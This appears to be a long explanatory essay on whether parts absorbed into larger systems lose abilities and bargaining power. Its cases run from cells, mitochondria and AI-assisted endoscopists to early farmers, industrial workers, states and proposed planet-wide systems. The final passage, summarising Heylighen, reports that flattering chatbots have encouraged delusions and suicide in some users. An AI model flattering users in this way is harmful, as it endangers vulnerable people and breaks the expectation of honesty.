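The cause of the loss is less certain than the loss itself. McShea admits that there is no positive evidence for selection for economy, although he can think of no other plausible explanation. Unneeded structures might also decay because selection no longer removes the mutations that damage them. If economy is the cause, the structures that use the most resources should disappear first, whereas decay through disuse should follow no such order. McShea also mentions an advantage that has little to do with saving resources. Parts that can act independently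 can destroy the whole, as cancer does, so a whole is safer with parts that work like simple machines.

### More capable and less independent

Levin told Musing Mind that evolution more often makes parts more capable. He reasons that a body relies on its parts to solve problems for themselves, so evolution makes an eye better at what it does. In an example from his laboratory, researchers can get cells in a tadpole's gut to build an eye by making them produce one particular ion channel, a protein that lets charged particles through a cell's membrane. The researchers don't have to tell the cells how to build an eye because the cells already have that ability, and a protist has no comparable ability.

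McShea counted the kinds of structure in a cell, while Levin's claim is about which problems a cell can solve, so McShea's counts do not refute it. A cell could lose several structures and still become better at its job.

To decide between them, biologists would have to give the same tasks to body cells and their free-living relatives, and record which cells need each ability. The informative cases are abilities that both need. For example, white blood cells and amoebae both crawl after bacteria and swallow them. If white blood cells do this at least as well as amoebae, and other shared abilities show the same result, Levin is right that parts stay competent where the whole relies on them. If body cells are generally worse at such tasks, the drain removes more than useless equipment. Abilities that only one kind of cell needs don't help decide. The drain predicts that body cells will be bad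 at surviving in a pond whose temperature and saltiness keep changing, which only a lone cell has to do, and Levin has no reason to disagree. The drain is also compatible with body cells getting better at building an eye, which only a body needs.

Premise 4 depends only on the abilities a part would need outside the whole. Levin agrees that body cells have lost those abilities. A heart surgeon has skills that no hunter-gatherer has, but would probably starve in the hunter-gatherer's forest.

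### Ratcheting

Losing an ability matters less if one's descendants can easily get it back. *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* (Libby, Conlin and colleagues, 2016) starts from the fact that simple groups of cells form very easily. In yeast, disabling a single gene makes the cells form clusters. Such an easy change should be easy to undo, and clustered yeast was about 10 per cent less fit than single cells in an experiment where nothing favoured clusters. So it is puzzling that many-celled life lasted long enough to become complex.

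They answer that cells in groups acquire traits that help them inside the group but would harm them outside it. In their simulations, a population repeatedly grows from 100 cells to 100,000, and then a random 100 survive to start again. Some cells live alone and some live in groups, and the environment favours one way of life or the other. A cell starts with a fitness of 1 if it lives the favoured way and 1 − c if it doesn't.

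Suppose c is 0.1 and the group cells have gained mutations that raise their fitness by a total of s while the environment favours groups. The environment then changes to favour living alone. In the model, cells that stay in groups keep a fifth of the benefit, and cells that go back to living alone lose s:

- fitness of a cell that stays: 0.9 + s/5
- fitness of a cell that leaves: 1 − s

Leaving stops being advantageous once s exceeds about 0.083. The average beneficial mutation in the model adds about 0.029, so three are enough. If the mutations did no harm outside the group, leaving would remain advantageous until s reached 0.5, which would take about 18 average mutations. (The worked figures are this reference's own, calculated from the model's rules.) The ratchet is weaker when leavers have more to gain. With c at 0.5, leaving remains advantageous until s reaches about 0.42, and Libby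 and colleagues saw no effect of ratcheting in the time they simulated.

Reverting can also become rarer. While groups have the advantage, offspring that revert to living alone do badly, so selection favours cells that rarely produce them. In the simulations, the chance of switching at each division fell from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Rarer switching and the accumulation of traits that are harmful outside the group reinforce each other. For example, if the favoured way of life changes every ten generations and each has a 10 per cent advantage while favoured, populations grow fastest when cells switch about 20 per cent of the time. If mutations reduce the advantage of living alone to 7 per cent, the best switching rate falls below one in a million.

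No cell in the model is forced to stay. Each mutation spreads because it immediately helps the cells that carry it, and it becomes harmful only when the environment changes.

Yeast may provide a real example. When researchers selected yeast for sinking quickly, it formed clusters, and several separate populations then evolved higher rates of programmed cell death. This presumably harms a yeast cell living alone, but it may keep clusters small enough for food to reach the cells inside. Nobody knows how common such traits are. The model also leaves out harmful mutations and represents only the cells, not the groups they form.

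Ratcheting can be reversed. *Adaptive evolutionary trajectories in complexity* describes another model, in which populations gain and lose simple forms of specialised group life even though the pressure on them stays constant and every mutation is beneficial. McShea reports that he and a colleague found equal numbers of moves up and down in hierarchy in the history of such transitions. Some organisms never ratchet. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* lives as separate amoebae until food runs out, when the amoebae gather into a slug that travels and releases spores. The spores become single amoebae again, so a lineage that lost the ability to live alone could not use the new food it had found.

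### Absorption without kinship

The cells of a body are usually clones, which seems to affect how fully the body can absorb them. According to *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, organisms whose cells can no longer survive and reproduce on their own have evolved only where cells stay together after dividing. The members of a human society are mostly unrelated, which gives some hope that they are safe from this kind of dependence.

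Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal cells, descend from free-living bacteria that began to live inside another, not closely related, kind of cell about two billion years ago. Today a human mitochondrion has 37 genes, of which 13 code for proteins, while a free-living bacterium such as *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes. Some of the missing genes disappeared, and others moved to the cell's nucleus. Mitochondria use over 1,000 kinds of protein and import nearly all of them from the surrounding cell. Because the cell's nucleus now holds the instructions for most of a mitochondrion's components, a mitochondrion outside the cell could not repair or copy itself for long.

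The bacteria that became mitochondria gained greatly in fitness from losing their independence, and their descendants now live in almost every animal, plant and fungus on Earth. So a part that can't leave may still thrive, as long as it and the whole succeed or fail together. Mitochondria only partly share their host's success. In most animals, only mothers pass them on, so none of a male's mitochondria reach the next generation, however many offspring he has.

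### What an outside option is worth

Unlike mitochondria, people negotiate the terms on which they belong to something. The mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for such negotiations, and it shows why the ability to leave matters even to those who never use it. Suppose a part and a whole can produce 100 units together and have to agree how to divide them. If they fail to agree, each gets its outside option, which is d for the part and e for the whole. Nash's solution gives the part the share x that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

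(x − d)(100 − x − e).

The best division of 100 units gives the part 50 + (d − e)/2, where d is what the part could get elsewhere and e is what the whole could get without the part. Each side receives its outside option plus half of what remains. If d is 40 and e is 0, the part gets 40 plus half of the remaining 60, or 70. If the part loses the ability to live apart, d falls to 0 and its share falls to 50. The part works as hard and produces as much as before, but 20 units that it used to receive now go to the whole.

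The part may still be better off, because parts usually lose their independence by specialising, which can increase the total. If the total rises above 140, half of it is more than the 70 the part used to get. A craftsman who joins a factory and forgets how to run a workshop may earn more than he did alone, even though his employer now has the stronger position.

Another standard model of bargaining, in which two sides take turns making offers, gives outside options a smaller role. A threat to leave for 40 has no effect if the part would get 50 by staying, because both sides know the part would be worse off leaving. Nash's formula fits better when the part can live on its 40 while the dispute continues, as strikers can if they have savings or grow much of their own food. An outside option is therefore most useful when the part can fall back on it for a while and then return.

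In both models, a part with no outside option still gets half of the 100 units because the whole gets nothing without it. This would no longer be true if the whole could replace the part. People who cannot leave can also protest from inside, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice", as opposed to "exit".

### Did human brains shrink?

If the complexity drain had affected humans biologically, the brain would be an obvious place to look for evidence. In 2021, the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued from a large collection of skulls that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago. They compared people to ants and suggested that members of larger societies could rely on knowledge stored in the group. In 2022, Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data and found no such decline. They objected, among other things, that the skulls were very unevenly spread over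 time, with a large share from the recent past.

Even if brains did shrink, it would be hard to say what people had lost. Brain size depends partly on body size, and a somewhat smaller brain may work just as well. Diet, disease and many other things also changed over the same period, so the explanation would need evidence that brains shrank more in societies that stored more knowledge in the group.

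McShea presents his discussion of humans as unsupported speculation. He thinks that life in a complex society may have made people less flexible and their days more regular. But he also considers the possibility that people kept the abilities of hunter-gatherers and now have spare capacity, which they use for science, technology and the arts.

### Doctors who work with AI

Skills can disappear much faster than brain tissue. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so doctors who find them more often prevent more cancers. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

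*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system in late 2021. Once introduced, the system was on for some days and off for others. The same 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, did the examinations in both periods.

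| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived, on days without it |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.5 to 10.5. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower. They suspect that doctors who get used to the system's help become less attentive without it, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI helped them. But the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change.

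The study did not assign doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes could explain the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

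The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. With the same doctors and similar patients, the rate on AI days should have been around 36 per cent, but it was 25.3 per cent. Either the doctors had become worse even with AI's help, or the system helped less than in the trials, or the patients were different. Adjusting for age and sex can't rule out the last explanation, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients.

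Another possibility is regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall, at 12.1 points. The five female endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 male endoscopists fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible reason for the large falls at the better centres.

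In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues accept the result but prefer to call it skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest, such as inspecting the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this safe if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads. In reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors describe the study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

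*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only this one study that directly showed a loss of skill among clinicians. Results for beginners may differ. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. The study looked back at the records of only six endoscopists, so it is weak evidence too, but a tool that points out what a trainee has missed could plausibly teach a skill as well as replace it.

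### Skills that people can relearn

A red blood cell can't grow a new nucleus, and a mitochondrion can't recover the thousands of genes it has lost. The Polish endoscopists still have the eyes and brains they used to learn their job. If they have become less attentive, a few months without AI might well restore their old detection rate. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the system switched off. The slime mould similarly keeps its ability to live alone because it has to use it.

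A skill is harder to relearn when nobody is left to teach it. Suppose a hospital has ten endoscopists who learned without AI, and one retires each year. For ten years, younger colleagues can ask one of them how to search a bowel unaided. After that, the hospital has to rely on textbooks, recordings or doctors from elsewhere. The loss is not inherited, because the next generation is born with the same ability to learn, but recovery could take years.

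The option to leave is worth less when regaining the ability to live apart takes a long time. If the company that supplies a hospital's AI doubles its price, the hospital can refuse to pay if its doctors work equally well without the AI. If they need a year to regain their skills, the hospital will probably pay for at least that year. Unlike a mitochondrion, which cannot regain the ability to live apart, the hospital can use that time to retrain its doctors and negotiate again.

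The endoscopists depend on one tool for one task, and they could lose the tool without losing their livelihood. Living apart from a whole economy would require many more skills, land, tools and other people. Few individuals have ever been able to do it, so the outside option that matters for humans is usually a community's. A village may have a farmer, a nurse and someone who can mend a pump, though none of them would last long alone. The village would lose its outside option if the last person who could mend the pump moved away and the manual was only online.

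## What organisations, states and economies have done to their members

A village that can't repair its own pump depends on people who can, and most of them work for a company or a state. People have depended on such organisations for thousands of years, so we can use history to test the argument in a way that we can't use gut cells or honeybees. The parts are humans, who can certainly suffer, and many of them left evidence of how they lived in records or at least in their bones.

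### Positions and the people who fill them

In *Power and the Structure of Society* (1974) and *The Asymmetric Society* (1982), the sociologist James Coleman called firms, unions, churches and government agencies "corporate actors", to distinguish them from natural persons. Medieval lawyers had worked out how a town or a monastery could own land, owe money and go to court in its own name. Coleman argued that from then on society contained both kinds of actor, and that corporate actors gradually gained power over natural persons.

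In Coleman's account, a corporate actor consists of positions that people occupy temporarily. If a bank's chief accountant dies, the position remains and someone else can fill it. The accountant wanted to earn a good salary, do interesting work and be home by six, but the position requires only accurate books. He contrasted this with the family, which traditionally took responsibility for its members as whole people, including the young and the old. An employer is interested only in the part of a person that does the job, and Coleman noted that corporate actors have little room for children.

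People create organisations by handing over control of resources, such as their savings or working hours, because pooled resources achieve more. But they can't be sure that the organisation will use those resources as they would have, and they deal with it on unequal terms. Suppose a bank's managers, who wish their customers no harm, add a £5 annual fee to a million accounts. The bank gains £5 million a year, enough to hire many lawyers, while each customer loses too little to justify spending an afternoon reading the contract.

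The political theorist David Runciman compares states and corporations to machines in *The Handover* (2023). He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man and likened it to clockwork. For Runciman, states and corporations are artificial agents that people built centuries before computers. They take in information, follow procedures and reach decisions that no official would have reached alone. They also outlive their members, so a state can take on debts that people not yet born will repay. Runciman credits them with much of the wealth and safety of modern life, but he doesn't think they have a conscience, even though a minister may lie awake over a war. He also points out that, unlike machines, they have human beings inside them and can do nothing without them.

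Coleman and Runciman explain how a group that counts as an agent could neglect its members. It is for historians and archaeologists to establish how often members have actually ended up worse off.

### Farming and the larger group

The biggest test is the change from hunting and gathering to farming, which began about 12,000 years ago and eventually included almost everyone. In *The economic origins of ultrasociality*, Gowdy and Krall (2015) argue that this change made human groups larger but left the people in them worse off. They use "ultrasociality" for a way of life with a complex division of labour, cities and an almost complete dependence on agriculture. They find it in humans and in some social insects, such as the ants that grow fungus for food.

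Gowdy and Krall's explanation is economic. A species that produces its own food has a large advantage over one that has to find it. Farming also rewards groups that actively manage land, seed and water, divide up the work, and operate on a larger scale. Groups that did these things better grew and displaced their rivals. This competition favours whatever makes the group larger and more productive, and Gowdy and Krall think individuals lost autonomy as a result. Krall has since taken the idea further. According to *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), she now asks whether human culture is strong enough to control what she calls the "economic superorganism".

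The journal printed the article with replies, several of them sceptical. Stith and Vigil (2016), in *Does ultrasociality really exist*, doubted that the category helps explain people's economic behaviour. Krasnow (2016), in *Ultrasociality without group selection*, objected that much of the psychology behind human cooperation is older than farming and looks designed to help individuals gain from cooperating. If so, that psychology could have arisen without competition between farming groups.

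Sheskin, Lambert and Baumard (2016) proposed instead a "biological market", in which individuals choose whom to cooperate with. A large society offers a wider choice of partners than a small one, so people would have joined large societies because doing so raised their own fitness, with no need for selection between groups. Sheskin and colleagues add that many of the harms Gowdy and Krall list, such as patriarchy, lower people's quality of life without lowering their fitness.

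Fitness and welfare can easily move in opposite directions. In an invented example, each woman in a foraging society has 4 children, of whom 2.02 on average live to become parents, while each woman in a farming society has 6, of whom 2.1 do. The foraging population grows by 1 per cent per generation and the farming population by 5 per cent. After 40 generations, or about a thousand years, there are about one and a half times as many foragers as at the start and seven times as many farmers. Yet a farming mother loses 3.9 children on average, almost twice as many as a foraging mother.

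Unlike a honeybee worker, the average early farmer probably gained fitness, leaving more descendants than the average forager. If farming harmed early farmers, the harm was to their welfare or self-direction. The market explanation is compatible with that harm but doesn't require a larger system with its own goals. Each family could have taken up farming for its own reasons, and millions of such decisions could have produced the misery.

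The descendants of early farmers could not easily go back to foraging. The population had grown too large for game and wild grain to feed everyone, so many people would have starved. Farming therefore worked as a ratchet, much as group life did for the simulated cells.

### What the skeletons show

Archaeologists can use height as evidence of how early farmers fared. Children who are often ill or hungry tend to grow into shorter adults, so a fall in average height suggests harder childhoods. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height during the transition to farming in 14 separate analyses, from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. In some other places, height stayed the same or increased.

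Height also depends heavily on genes, and farming often arrived with migrants. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height fell sharply when farming arrived. Early European farmers might therefore have been short because of the genes they inherited, however well they ate.

Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2021), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of prehistoric stature variation*, tried to separate the two explanations. They had both DNA and long bone measurements for 160 ancient Europeans, 65 women and 95 men, who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. They estimated each person's adult height from the bones. From the DNA they calculated a polygenic score, which adds up the effects of many genetic variants associated with height in living people. They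 then calculated how far each person was above or below the height their score predicted, and compared the averages for each period.

| Period | People | Height against prediction, compared with the Neolithic | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Palaeolithic and Mesolithic (foragers) | 24 | +4.47 cm | 0.016 |
| Neolithic (first farmers) | 39 | – | – |
| Copper Age | 58 | +2.67 cm | 0.052 |
| Bronze Age | 32 | +3.33 cm | 0.032 |
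| Iron Age | 7 | +3.95 cm | 0.094 |

Relative to the heights their genes predicted, the first farmers were about 4.5 centimetres shorter than the foragers before them. The estimate is rough because the two groups had only 24 and 39 people. The P value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 8 centimetres, and allowing for the number of comparisons weakens the evidence. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for each person's overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 3.48 centimetres (P = 0.056).

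These figures come from the preprint. The peer-reviewed version, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022), uses a slightly larger sample, finds a somewhat smaller gap, and suggests that poorer nutrition or more disease may partly explain the result.

The genetic correction is also incomplete. Inherited differences account for about 80 per cent of the variation in height in many modern populations, but the polygenic scores accounted for only about 4 per cent among these skeletons. Most of the genetic influence therefore remains in the gap that is supposed to reflect health. This is partly because the scores are based on data from living British people. *Vittrup Man*, a study of a single prehistoric skeleton from Denmark, warns that inferences from such data to people so distant in time and ancestry need "large reservations".

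Skeletons are also hard to interpret because cemeteries contain only the dead, a problem James Wood and colleagues called the osteological paradox in 1992. Suppose that frail children in a foraging band usually die at five, while frail children in a farming village survive and grow into short adults. The village's adult skeletons will be shorter on average, although more of its children lived. The same paradox affects the porous skull bones and grooves in tooth enamel that archaeologists read as signs of childhood illness, because these develop only in people who survive an illness for a while.

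Still, there are independent reasons to expect that early farmers were less healthy. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* mentions a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine, and permanent settlements where infections spread more easily. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe, and its title describes impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. Farming probably made many childhoods worse, though how much worse is uncertain.

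#### Was the larger group to blame?

Heights in the table recover after the Neolithic. This makes it hard to use the evidence to show that absorption harms the parts, because European societies were becoming larger and more complex throughout the recovery. If deeper absorption made people shorter, heights should have kept falling.

The record from southwest Asia raises a similar problem. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, finds no sign that the division of labour increased in the region's early farming settlements. It became complex only with the first city-states, less than 6,000 years ago. Uruk, with about 40,000 inhabitants at its peak, had more than ten trades, and Egyptian texts from some 3,900 years ago mention more than 60. Most people in the first farming villages could do most of the work, so they were not very specialised parts of a larger system.

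Height may also have been falling before farming began. *Evolutionary Strategies for Body Size* cites research that found a decline from the early Upper Palaeolithic to both the Mesolithic, when Europeans were still foragers, and the Neolithic. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* covers 30,000 years in the central Mediterranean and describes trends that lasted for millennia before and after the transition to farming. Diet and disease explain this timing better than group size does.

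The skeletons do support a weaker claim, that a way of life can spread across a continent while the people who live it grow up less healthy than their predecessors. A system's success is therefore poor evidence that it is good for its members.

### Early industry

Industrialisation is easier to study because governments and employers kept records. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. He calls this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in the 1830s was about 29 years in England's large provincial cities, compared with around 41 in England and Wales as a whole.

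In the United States, income per person grew quickly during much of the nineteenth century, but Dora Costa and Richard Steckel estimated that average height among native-born white men fell from about 173.5 centimetres for those born in 1830 to about 169 for those born in 1890. The usual explanations are crowded towns, diseases that travelled along new transport routes, and more expensive meat and milk.

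Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz have questioned whether men's average height really fell. Many of the measurements come from army volunteers. When the economy does well, tall and healthy men can find better jobs than soldiering, so the army takes shorter recruits even if the population's average height hasn't changed. Ariell Zimran corrected for this selection in American data and still found a decline. The fall in height is probably real in the United States, but the objection is a good reason to distrust small changes in any height series that relies on volunteers.

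The later gains are far larger than any of these losses. Allen's figures show that British real wages rose by 123 per cent between 1840 and 1900, while output per worker rose by 90 per cent. The average height of young European men increased by about 11 centimetres in a little over a century. Since 1800, world life expectancy has risen from around 30 years to more than 70, and average income has increased more than tenfold after inflation. Billions of people came to live longer and better inside the largest systems ever built, which counts against the claim that large systems usually ruin their members.

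#### Why the later period was better

Allen explains the pause and its end without assuming that anybody became kinder. New machines first raised the demand for capital, so profits took a larger share of income. Factory owners saved and invested much of this profit, and as the stock of machines grew, wages eventually caught up. An economy can recover from a bad half-century, but many workers lived their whole lives during this one, and those who died in 1835 gained nothing from the later rise in wages.

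Workers could not clean a city's water with higher wages, though, because that took knowledge and public money. Few doctors before the 1860s believed that germs cause disease, and whether a town spent the money depended partly on who could vote.

The economist Grant Miller compared US states before and after they gave women the vote, which they did at different dates between 1869 and 1920. He found that local spending on public health rose soon after the change and that child deaths fell by 8 to 15 per cent. Germ theory was available to all the states at the same time, so it can't easily explain why the improvement followed each state's reform.

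A government that its people cannot vote out may do a great deal for their welfare, but they have little protection when it stops. Under such a government, life expectancy in China rose from a little over 40 around 1950 to about 65 in 1980. But the same government's policies caused a famine between 1959 and 1961 that killed tens of millions of people, and there were no opposition newspapers to contradict local officials who reported full granaries. Amartya Sen has argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He also noted that democratic India, which avoided such a famine after independence, did less than China about ordinary hunger.

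### How members get their interests counted

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) studies how people respond when an organisation gets worse. It distinguishes between exit (leaving) and voice (protesting from inside). Economists had mostly trusted exit, because they expected a firm that lost customers to improve.

Hirschman began with a case where losing customers did not push an organisation to improve. The Nigerian railways carried groundnuts badly over long distances even though lorries competed with them. He reasoned that the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. Because the railway could rely on the state to cover its losses, their exit gave its managers no reason to improve. Exit puts pressure on an organisation only if the organisation needs what the leavers take with them, so citizens face the same problem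 in states that can do without their taxes.

Hirschman argued that loyalty can help because someone reluctant to leave has more reason to speak up. But an organisation can also exploit loyalty, for example by asking devoted staff to work unpaid at weekends.

The vote is a form of voice that those in charge can't simply ignore. It can change a decision without changing how much anyone cares about anyone else. For example, a town of 1,000 households might consider a sewer that would cost £2,000 a year and be worth £4 a year to each household, or £4,000 in all. The 200 households that own property would each pay £10 a year for it. If only owners vote, they reject the sewer, because each would lose £6 a year. If every household votes, the sewer passes by 800 to 200.

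Suppose the sewer would empty next to 50 of the poorer households and do £100 worth of damage to each. The total harm would exceed the benefit, but the town would still vote for the sewer by 750 to 250. Those 50 households need a legal right that the majority can't vote away, such as a right to stop the work or to demand compensation. Compensating each household with £100 would cost the town another £5,000 a year, so it would probably look for a different place to put the outlet. Such a right works like the veto in the earlier model with plans X, Y and Z.

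How well rights protect people depends on who enforces them. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech and assembly, but over the following two years the security police executed about 680,000 people. Citizens whose rights the state has violated normally turn to a court, which is itself part of the state. This works where judges can rule against the government without losing their jobs.

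#### Rights for the group itself

Corporate actors have legal rights too, and these can conflict with the rights of persons. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit accept that some groups are agents, and even persons in the sense that they can take on obligations and answer for them. But they deny that such groups therefore deserve the same rights as people. They hold that something is good only if it is good for individual human beings or other creatures that can feel, so a group should have a right only as far as this serves individuals.

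By this standard, a company should be able to own property and sign contracts, since customers and workers couldn't deal with it otherwise, but it has no claim to a vote. The hard cases depend on facts about who benefits. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what corporations spend independently on political speech. Defenders of the ruling say it protects citizens who speak through associations. Critics reply that it lets managers spend other people's money to influence the rules meant to restrain them. Both arguments appeal to the interests of persons, so List and Pettit's principle clarifies what each side needs to prove but doesn't settle who is right.

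The principle is a standard for what people should grant to groups, not a prediction of what groups will do. A wealthy company may campaign for rights that serve only its shareholders, and may well succeed.

### How far people resemble cells

Organisations, states and economies have treated their members much better than the example of the climber and his skin would suggest. One possible reason is that humans run them. Directors and ministers eat, fall ill and have children like everybody else, so they understand what members need and share many of the same dangers.

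Shared needs give less protection than one might hope, as the history of leaded petrol illustrates. American companies began selling it in 1923, and the next year several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning. The executives and their children breathed the same air as everyone else, but the last country didn't stop selling leaded petrol for cars until 2021. An executive's family suffered a tiny fraction of the total harm, while his salary depended on the sales. Shared needs should work better against dangers that would hit the people in charge as hard as anyone, such as the collapse of the food supply.

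Unlike a gut cell that receives a signal to die, humans in an organisation can also judge an order and refuse it. An officer ordered to act against a crowd, for example, may recognise his neighbours in it. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and many of them expected the police and soldiers to shoot. The local commanders held back and the march passed peacefully.

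People also differ from cells in belonging to several groups at once. A nurse may be a member of a hospital, a union, a church, a family and a state. If the hospital treats her badly, the union can support a strike, and a court can make the hospital pay what it owes her. A skin cell has no other group to turn to when its body harms it. Carmel reports a related objection to the idea that human societies are turning into organisms. The objection is that people cooperate less within any one group when their loyalties are divided among many. Belonging to several groups protects a person less when the groups want the same thing, as when state, church and employer all urge a young man to enlist.

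People can also leave most of the systems they belong to. They can usually change jobs or churches, though it may be difficult. Leaving a country is harder, and fewer than 4 per cent of the world's people live outside the one where they were born. A state may fear exit enough to block it, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after around three million people had left.

Hirschman returned to this case in 1993. He had expected exit to weaken voice, as it did on the Nigerian railways, and for most of East Germany's history it had, because many critics went west. In 1989 the two reinforced each other. Tens of thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary after it opened its border with Austria, and seeing them leave prompted others to protest, some of whom chanted that they were staying. The Wall opened a month after the Leipzig march.

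The East Germans left one state and moved directly into another. Carmel argues that leaving society altogether was rare but possible for members of a hunter-gatherer band, who had most of the skills they needed to start again on their own. He thinks it has been almost impossible since the first cities, because no small group has all the necessary skills. For nearly everyone today, leaving means finding another society that will take them in on better terms. The East Germans had an unusually good one next door, which gave them citizenship as soon as they arrived.

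## Planet-wide systems and whether humans are becoming parts of them

The East Germans could leave because they had another state to go to, but people who disliked the terms of a planet-wide system would have nowhere else to go. Premise 5 of the argument is that such systems, with humans as their parts, are forming or could form. Over the past century, several writers have claimed that one already exists or is coming, but they disagree about what its goals would be and whether people should welcome it.

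### Four candidates

Teilhard de Chardin's global mind, which Hoel first found beautiful and then horrifying, is called the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind. Teilhard developed the idea in Paris in the 1920s, alongside the philosopher Édouard Le Roy and the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, shortly after his death, he described a layer of thought spreading over the Earth as life had before it. He believed that matter tends to become more complex and therefore more conscious, and that human minds will eventually converge on a final unity, the Omega Point. He thought people would not dissolve into it, because a true union makes its members more distinct, and he saw totalitarian states as a corruption of the idea. He expected love to bring this union about, a claim that is hard to test.

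Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has long argued that people and computers are growing together into a global brain. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), he described world society as a living system in which markets coordinate production and the computer network acts as a nervous system. He expected people to become freer and more diverse as they joined it.

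In a series of papers from 2014 onwards, the geologist Peter Haff described the technosphere, the worldwide system of power stations, roads, factories, communication networks and bureaucracies, together with the people who run and use them. It needs a constant supply of energy and materials, and Haff thought it acts to maintain that supply whoever is nominally in charge. Most people have to do some work that keeps it running, few can noticeably change what it does, and it has to keep most people fit enough to function.

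In *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (2022), Adam Frank, David Grinspoon and Sara Walker ask whether a planet can be intelligent. By planetary intelligence they mean collective knowledge that operates across a whole planet and is part of how its linked systems work. They describe four stages:

- **Immature biosphere:** life exists, as it did on the early Earth, but does little to regulate the planet.
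- **Mature biosphere:** life strongly affects the air and oceans in ways that help to keep the planet fit for life.
- **Immature technosphere:** a civilisation has worldwide effects but undermines the conditions it depends on. Frank and colleagues place the present Earth here.
- **Mature technosphere:** technology and the biosphere sustain each other.

| Candidate | What it consists of | What it would steer towards |
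|---|---|---|
| Noosphere | Human minds and their shared thought | Greater consciousness and final unity |
| Global brain | People, computers and AI in one network | Solutions to its members' problems |
| Technosphere | Worldwide technology and the people in it | A continuing supply of energy and materials |
| Planetary intelligence (mature technosphere) | Life, technology, air and oceans | A planet that stays habitable |

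The proposed planet-wide systems consist largely of the same people and machines, and differ mainly in their supposed goals. To count as optimising, a system must have a state that it returns to after disturbances. The technosphere is the easiest candidate to test, because statisticians measure energy use every year. The noosphere is the hardest, because nobody has a measure of how far human minds have converged.

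### Heylighen's hopeful view

A global brain would be more alarming if the AI systems inside it had purposes of their own. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that they don't, based on how living things came to have purposes.

An organism constantly rebuilds its own components, a process called autopoiesis, and dies if it stops. Natural selection removed organisms that neglected this process, and the survivors have preferences that help keep it going. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection by rejecting a bad action before it kills the animal. People have many of them, from thirst to a sense of fairness, and they don't add up to a single score.

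An AI model does not produce its own components. If the electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to restore the supply. Users give it goals, and it can only set itself smaller goals that serve theirs. Developers and customers keep the systems they find useful and drop the others. Training similarly strengthens the responses that people like within a single model. Heylighen concludes that this selection makes AI submissive and gives it no desire to dominate. He considers the submissiveness itself dangerous, since chatbots that flatter their users have encouraged delusions and even suicide in some of them.

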